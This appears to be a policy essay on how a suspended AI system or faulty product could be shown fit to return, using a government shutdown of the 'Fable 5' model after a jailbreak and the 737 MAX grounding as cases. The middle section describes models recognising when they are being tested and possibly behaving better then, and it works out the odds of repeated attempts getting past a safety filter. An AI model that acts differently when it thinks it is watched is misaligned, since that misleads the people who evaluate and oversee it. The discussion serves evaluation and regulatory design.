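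Critics across the political spectrum think the framework is voluntary in name only. On 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. It got approval for a general release about two weeks later. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that generally favours technology companies' freedom to build, called the result an involuntary system of preapproval. OpenAI might have agreed to the delay anyway, but it had just seen that a company that refused could have its models suspended.

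State law offers no clearer procedure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of advanced models to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but the law does not let any state official suspend a model, so it has no rules for reinstating one. It probably would not have required a report on Amazon's jailbreak, because its definition of a critical incident mostly requires actual harm.

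New York's RAISE Act, whose duties start in January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for reports and also relies on fines. The legislature's original version would have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor's amendments removed that ban, which a court might have used to block a model.

### Proposals for a proper procedure

Anthropic and many of the order's critics agree that the government should be able to stop a dangerous model, but they object to how it acted in June. The Atlantic Council, a foreign policy think tank, wants the Commerce Department to publish criteria for restricting a model already in use. The criteria would define which abilities trigger a review, how severe a flaw must be, how much notice the company gets and how it can appeal. Some technical details could stay classified.

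Published criteria would help a company avoid a shutdown, but the Atlantic Council's list does not include what evidence a company must produce to end one. An appeal would help a company that thinks the order was wrong from the start, but a company that accepts the order and repairs its model needs a test to pass. The government could easily add one by requiring every stop order to state what would end it. In June, for example, it could have asked Anthropic to let CAISI try the jailbreak on a thousand pieces of software, and set in advance how many successes it would tolerate.

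The Atlantic Council also proposes requiring the government to make a written finding of "broad, ongoing harm" before it shuts down a public model, and to send that finding to congressional committees within 48 hours. This might have prevented the June order, since nobody had publicly shown that the jailbreak had hurt anyone. But the bar seems too high. If a jailbreak let amateurs attack power stations, the government would have good reason to act before the first attack, when there would be no ongoing harm to find. Requiring a finding of serious and likely harm, with the evidence attached, would work better.

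Emergency orders would expire after 30 days unless the government renewed them with new evidence. The Fable 5 order lasted 18 days, so this rule would not have ended it sooner. It would still have changed the negotiations, because Anthropic would have known that it could wait, and officials would have known that they needed a case by mid-July. The risk is that a model could return unrepaired because officials missed a deadline, which would reverse the burden of proof applied to the 737 MAX. The government could reduce this risk by repeating the original test just before the deadline, and a jailbreak that still worked should count as new evidence.

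Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, goes further by proposing a new agency, created by statute and built around CAISI. It would review advanced models for 30 days before release. In an emergency, it would have 72 hours to check a specific claim and could then impose a temporary order. It would have to publish or file a written decision within 30 days. The burden of proof would stay with the government throughout. The agency could scale its response to the threat, with a patch and monitoring for a narrow jailbreak, restricted access for a more serious one, and a shutdown only for an acute threat.

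The range of responses is probably the most useful part of this plan. If Anthropic's account is right, the June jailbreak called for a patch, and the company could have developed one while Fable 5 kept running with stricter filters. If the government's fears were justified, the agency could have limited Fable 5 to known customers, as Lutnick later did with Mythos 5. Three days is a short time to test a model, but checking one claim takes much less work than a full review, especially for an agency that tested the model before release.

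Some critics think such an agency would do more harm than good. AEI, a free-market think tank, argues that government vetting adapts slowly and protects established companies from new competitors. The James Madison Institute warns that any president could turn a review body into a political weapon, and prefers voluntary testing by CAISI. Rasser replies that the system is already open to abuse, because a private report from one company to a cabinet secretary set off the June shutdown. He would give the agency's leaders fixed terms, fund the agency through Congress and require it to explain its decisions in public.

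The June case weakens the argument for relying on voluntary testing. Anthropic says it worked with the US government and others for weeks before the launch to test Fable 5's safeguards, but the government shut the model down three days after release. Voluntary tests can find flaws, but they don't determine what happens when someone finds another one later. The worry about political misuse is harder to answer. Fixed terms and written reasons would make abuse more visible and somewhat harder, but a president determined to punish a company could still look for other ways.

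Money and staff are a more practical problem. CAISI has about 30 staff and has received roughly $30 million in total since 2024, according to Rasser. Under a separate proposal, CAISI would have to evaluate each advanced model, but developers could release a model if CAISI missed its deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) argues that such a review depends on the agency's capacity to finish on time. A decision to return a suspended model to service would depend on the same capacity. An understaffed agency would either keep a repaired model offline for too long or rely on the developer's own tests, as the public largely has to do with Fable 5.

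Reporting duties could also backfire. If telling the government about a jailbreak can lead to a shutdown within a day, companies have a reason not to report jailbreaks or not to look for them. The Atlantic Council therefore suggests that the thresholds for review should not depend on what companies volunteer. Companies would have a better reason to report flaws if a rule let them keep a model running while they fixed a flaw they had reported themselves, unless the danger was acute.

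Congress has started to consider bills on the subject, including the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act. Brookings argues that export orders should meet the same statutory standards as the rest of AI regulation. Otherwise, a future commerce secretary who found a new procedure set by Congress too slow could bypass it by sending another "is informed" letter.

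## What counts as proof that the fault is fixed

A firm that wants to bring a stopped system back may have to support four different claims:

- It knows what caused the incident.
- The fault is gone.
- The repair has not broken anything else.
- The whole system is safe enough to use.

People can easily confuse evidence for one of these claims with evidence for the next. Suppose the firm behind the imaginary triage program discovers that its training data contained very few sepsis patients without a fever. That would explain why the program ranked such patients too low, but it would not be evidence that a retrained version recognises them. Waymo's engineers found the cause of the school bus fault within weeks, but its cars still passed stopped buses after the repair. A firm can also remove a fault it doesn't understand, for example by going back to a version that never had it.

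A test made up only of sepsis cases can't show whether the retrained program now ranks other patients wrongly. The program might rank all the earlier sepsis cases correctly by treating everyone with a fast pulse as urgent, which would make people with a heart attack and a normal pulse wait longer.

The firm could look for side effects by comparing the old and new versions on patients with other conditions. If the new version does no worse on any of them, the repair probably broke nothing. But if the program ranked strokes badly from the start, this comparison would not reveal it. Deciding whether the program is safe enough requires an outside standard, such as a maximum error rate or how well nurses do without the program.

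A few tests may be enough to confirm that an ordinary bug is fixed, but the number of tests matters a lot for a model's errors of judgment.

### How many clean tests are enough

Suppose testers give the repaired program n cases and it ranks all of them correctly. It could still fail on the next one, but a long clean run makes a high failure rate implausible. If the program fails on a share p of cases, its chance of getting through n cases without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance is only 5%:

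(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. So n × p is about 3, and the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues give it for samples of more than 30 in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), and urge surgeons to remember it when they read about an operation with no complications. A surgeon who has done 50 operations without a death can claim only that the death rate is probably below 6%. The 95% means that a program that failed more often than the bound would pass the test less than 5% of the time.

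To support the claim with 95% confidence that the triage program fails in under 1% of cases, testers need 299 trials without a failure, because 0.99^299 is just below 0.05 and 0.99^298 is just above it. For a claim of under 0.1%, they need 2,995. If the testers decide in advance to allow one failure, they need 473 trials for the 1% claim.

To pass reliably, a system must have a failure rate well below the threshold. One that fails in 0.5% of cases meets the 1% standard but has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 trials without a failure. At a failure rate of 0.1%, the chance is still only 74%. A test that allows no failures therefore keeps some systems that meet the standard off the market. The remedy is to run more trials and allow a few failures.

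Repeated attempts at a test weaken the evidence that a pass provides. A version that fails in 1% of cases has about a 5% chance of passing 299 test cases by luck. If a firm submitted fourteen such versions, at least one would probably pass. A regulator therefore needs to know about failed attempts and should use new test cases for each attempt.

RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) gives the best-known result of this kind: driverless cars would have to cover about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher than the US rate. That distance is 3 divided by the US rate at the time, which was about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles according to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need twelve and a half years to cover it.

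Showing that driverless cars are better than human drivers takes far longer. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) reports that RAND estimated it would take 5 billion miles to show a 20% improvement, Volvo 5 billion for 50%, and Mobileye 30 billion for 99.9%. It criticises all three estimates for using a bell-curve approximation, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes.

Less serious events are more common, so it takes fewer miles to test whether their rate is acceptable. RAND put the 2013 rate at 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so fewer than 4 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that a self-driving fleet matches it. But a low injury rate doesn't rule out a rare and deadly fault, such as pulling over with a pedestrian under the car.

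Robotaxi fleets have grown since RAND made its calculation. If Waymo's half a million weekly trips averaged five miles, its cars would cover 275 million miles in about two years. But they would use many versions of the software in that time, and strictly speaking the count restarts with each version.

### Why AI strains the arithmetic

The rule of three requires that trials be independent and that each have the same chance of failure, as O'Reilly's *Case Summary* points out. Tests of AI systems often meet neither condition.

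Test cases are rarely a random sample of real-world use. If the triage firm made its 299 cases by lightly editing the records of 20 patients, the test would be closer to 20 independent trials than 299, and the upper bound on the failure rate would be about 14% instead of 1%.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence that tests of language models differ from ordinary use. Twelve models judged whether each transcript came from a test or from real use, across 413 of the first kind and 333 of the second. By the paper's measure, a model shown one of each would pick out the test between 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The real conversations came from public collections and may not match any company's traffic, but if a model can tell the two apart this often, the tests are not a random sample of use.

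The average failure rate matters less when attackers are looking for the inputs that fail. Someone who tries 299 independent variants against a filter that blocks 99% of attempts has a 95% chance of getting through at least once. Fable 5's new classifier reportedly blocks the known technique in over 99% of cases. The filter is still useful because a company can cut off a user after the first few dozen attempts, but the block rate alone doesn't establish how hard the system is to break. It would help to know how many hours skilled people spent trying to break it.

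A language model also usually chooses its words partly at random, so the same request can produce a safe answer once and a dangerous one the next time. If a request goes wrong one time in ten, a single test has a 90% chance of missing the problem, and testers need 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it. In 2025 tests by the safety lab Apollo Research, which Li and colleagues cite, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being evaluated in up to a third of runs. A tester who looked at only one or two runs could easily have missed this behavior.

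Retraining can move a fault elsewhere or change other behaviour unintentionally. Li and colleagues cite a 2026 finding that OpenAI's o3 model began to reason about its own evaluation during training meant only to improve its abilities. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of remarks about being tested rose from 20% to 80% during training.

Those remarks matter because a model that recognises a test may behave better during the test than afterwards. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) warns that results would overstate how well the model's behaviour matches what its developers want. Internal signs of this recognition seem to be common. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that test prompts could be distinguished from ordinary ones by the internal activity of all six models it examined.

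A model may recognise a test without acting differently because of it. Li and colleagues measured only recognition, and they asked the models directly, which probably gives an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted. But they also cite experiments in which strengthening or weakening a model's internal signal for "this is a test" changed its safety-related behaviour, so test recognition is a real problem for at least some models.

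Evaluation awareness is also hard to summarise in one number. A model may suspect a test of its skill, such as keeping to a word limit, without suspecting a test of its safety. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* points out that the share of runs mentioning a test can change while the part that matters for safety stays the same. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, argues that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness was measured.

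### Replays, outside testers and safety cases

The most obvious test of a repair is to replay the incident. The triage firm would run the new version on the records of the patients it had ranked too low, then on variants with a different age, temperature or order of symptoms. The variants matter because a model can memorize the original cases. For the same reason, someone outside the firm should keep some of these test cases secret until the repair is finished.

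Replays also make a test harder to recognise, because they start from real use. Li and colleagues describe a method, published by OpenAI researchers in 2025, that removes the model's last reply from a real conversation and has another model write a new one. But Li and colleagues found that even after they replaced the last nine messages, the original model's style still affected how much the conversation looked like a test.

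A replay works less well when the system's own actions change what happens next. If a repaired robotaxi brakes a second earlier, the recording no longer shows what its cameras would have seen. The company then needs a simulator or a staged scene, and has to show it is realistic enough.

A firm that tests its own system can choose cases it knows the system handles well and stop when the results look good. An outside tester who picks the cases, sets the pass mark beforehand and reports every attempt removes much of that freedom. But an independent test can still have too small a sample, and a tester who can only send the system questions may miss what someone with access to the model's internal activity would find.

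A safety case brings the evidence together by attaching it to each step of the argument that the system is safe enough. For the triage program, it could look like this:

| Claim | Evidence from the firm | What a reviewer should ask |
|---|---|---|
| The firm knows the cause | Adding sepsis cases without fever to the training data removes the errors | Do the errors come back if the firm takes those cases out again? |
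| The fault is gone | No misses on 299 new sepsis cases | Who chose the cases, and from which hospitals? |
| The repair broke nothing else | The old and new versions do equally well on 5,000 other patients | How many of them had rare but deadly conditions? |
| The program is safe enough | It misses fewer urgent patients than nurses do without it | Did the nurses work under normal conditions? |

The third row shows that a large test can still be weak. If only 20 of the 5,000 patients had a torn aorta, the failure rate for that condition could still be as high as about 14% even if the test found no failures.

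Laying out the argument this way makes a missing step easier to see and lets a regulator reject one part without starting again. But a well-organised document can look complete even though nobody thought of the hazard that matters. Li and colleagues add that any safety case built on tests the model can easily recognise as tests must allow for the possibility that the model would behave differently in real use. They suggest reporting, alongside each result, how recognisable the test is.

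### A staged return in numbers

Because no test matches real use exactly, a system can return in stages, with limits on its use and *stopping rules* that determine in advance which results will halt the return. Suppose each of the forty hospitals sees ten patients with sepsis a week. The hospitals switched the triage program off because it ranked 6% of these patients too low, while nurses working alone ranked only 3% too low. The firm now says the repaired version ranks fewer than 1% too low.

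| Stage | Use of the program | Sepsis patients | Misses allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | Runs silently at all forty hospitals, and nurses don't see its rankings | 400 | 3 |
| Weeks 2 to 4 | Nurses at ten hospitals use it but recheck everyone it ranks low; it runs silently at the other thirty | 1,200 | 5 |
| From week 5 | Nurses at all forty hospitals use it | 1,600 in each four-week period | 8 |

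If the repair failed and the program still misses 6%, it should make about 24 errors in the first week and would almost certainly make more than three. Those errors harm nobody because no nurse sees the rankings. Five misses in 1,200 give an upper bound of about 0.9% on the miss rate, so passing the second stage supports the firm's claim. A program with a true miss rate of 0.2% would pass both stages about 96% of the time, while one with a rate of 1% would pass both less than 1% of the time.

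The limit from week 5 is meant to catch the effects of later changes, such as an update or a new kind of patient. If the miss rate rose to 1%, the program would have about a 98% chance of exceeding the limit within a four-week period. At 0.2%, it would set off a false alarm in fewer than one period in a hundred. Some events, such as a death linked to one of the program's rankings, should stop it whatever the count. The person with the power to stop it should not answer to the firm's sales staff. Hospitals would need a few extra days before each decision, because doctors often confirm sepsis only after further tests.

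If the repair works, about 36 more patients would be missed in the first four weeks than with an immediate return, because most nurses are still working without the program. If the repair failed, an immediate return would lead to about 12 extra missed patients a week until somebody noticed. The silent week is the most worthwhile part of the delay, since it accounts for only about 11 of the 36 and would almost certainly expose a failed repair. A regulator that wanted a faster return could shorten the second stage, but only that stage tests whether nurses use the rankings sensibly.

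### How the 737 MAX returned to service

The decision to return the Boeing 737 MAX to service is one of the best documented of its kind. Crashes in October 2018 and March 2019 killed 346 people. In each, a faulty sensor gave the wrong angle between the wings and the oncoming air, which triggered MCAS, software that lowers the nose by moving the horizontal tail. MCAS activated again after the pilots countered it, and they eventually lost control.

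The FAA (2020) lists seven problems that Boeing had to fix before the agency ended the twenty-month grounding in November 2020. MCAS now compares readings from two sensors and ignores both if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It activates only once per event and stops while the pilots can still control the nose with the column alone. A warning that the sensors disagree, which had worked only on aircraft with an optional display, became standard. Boeing also added or revised eight emergency procedures.

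Some of the changes fixed problems that were unrelated to the causes of the two crashes and that a test replaying only those crashes would have missed. A review of the whole system found an extremely unlikely computer failure that pilots would have had to catch quickly, so Boeing added a monitor that shuts down the faulty command. It also found wires that ran too close together, which broke safety rules and could have let a short circuit move the tail.

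The FAA's work on pilot training shows why evidence applies only to the software version tested. An FAA board evaluated an early version of Boeing's new software and concluded that pilots needed only ground training. Boeing then changed the software several times, so the board had to evaluate it again. For the final version, the FAA required simulator training as well.

Boeing ran most of the tests itself. The FAA analysed more than 4,000 hours of the company's flight and simulator testing and did about 50 hours of its own. But FAA staff spent more than 60,000 hours on the review and did not delegate any MCAS approvals to Boeing. A separate board of experts from NASA, the US Air Force, a government transport research centre and the FAA checked the work. None of them had taken part in the original certification. According to the FAA's *737 MAX Timeline* (2022), the agency dealt with all the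 board's recommendations for the return to service before lifting the ban.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set four conditions of its own instead of relying on the FAA's conclusion. According to Wings Magazine, they were a sufficient understanding of both accidents, approved and mandatory design changes, an independent review of the wider design, and trained pilots. These conditions come close to the claims that the cause is known, the fault is gone and the rest of the system is safe.

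EASA's *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021) says that its own pilots, in flight tests and simulators, found that some simulated failures turned out differently from what Boeing's documents predicted, though none of the differences was unsafe. The results did not fully support the safe use of certain high-precision approaches, so EASA banned those and let the aircraft return for everything else. EASA also found that the weaknesses in Boeing's development of MCAS were "not an isolated case". Boeing agreed to improve its methods and to study the cockpit alerts within 12 months of the return. EASA had only about 20 experts on the case, which suggests that a second authority can add a lot without repeating every test.

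The 737 MAX returned to service gradually. Each aircraft needed a sensor test and a flight without passengers, according to the FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Reading Room*. American Airlines planned to start with one daily round trip between Miami and New York. Even this thorough review did not cover every kind of fault. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in flight because bolts were missing, a manufacturing fault that no test of the flight controls would have caught.

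Critics attacked both the testing and the secrecy. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Wicker Releases Committee’s FAA Investigation Report* (2020) concluded that Boeing had improperly influenced a simulator test of how fast pilots react when MCAS fails. A whistleblower said Boeing staff had told the pilots to "get right on that pickle switch", the control they needed. One pilot still took four times as long as Boeing and the FAA had assumed, according to Anchorage Daily News' *Boeing ‘inappropriately coached’ FAA test pilots during review of 737 Max* (2020). The FAA replied that the committee's report contained "a number of unsubstantiated allegations" and that its own review was thorough, according to DW's *Boeing 737 Max cockpit testing criticized*.

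The coaching may not have affected the aircraft's safety much, because the FAA required a design that no longer depends on quick reactions. The coaching is more worrying as a sign of how the tests were run. Pilots who have just been told which switch to use are much like a model that has recognised a test, and their results can't establish how an unprepared crew would react.

The FAA published a long summary of its review, the independent board's final report and the required changes, and it invited comments on the training, but it kept most of the underlying evidence secret. Flyers Rights' *Boeing 737 MAX Documents FOIA Oral Argument on Thursday, April 20* describes the passenger group's complaint that the public could not see what Boeing had submitted or what the FAA had relied on. The group sued for the documents, and the FAA withheld or redacted most of the more than 100 it found, although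 Boeing's chief executive had promised "the most open book the world has ever seen".

In *Flyers Rights Education Fund v. Federal Aviation Administration* (Tatel, 2023), an appeals court held that general promises of openness did not commit the FAA to releasing Boeing's confidential information. The withheld material included Boeing's methods for showing that the aircraft met the rules and some of the FAA's comments on them. Six aviation safety experts had supported the passenger group, but they could not check the tests behind the FAA's decision. A regulator of AI systems could avoid much of this kind of dispute by requiring firms to submit test results in a publishable form, with confidential design details in a separate file.
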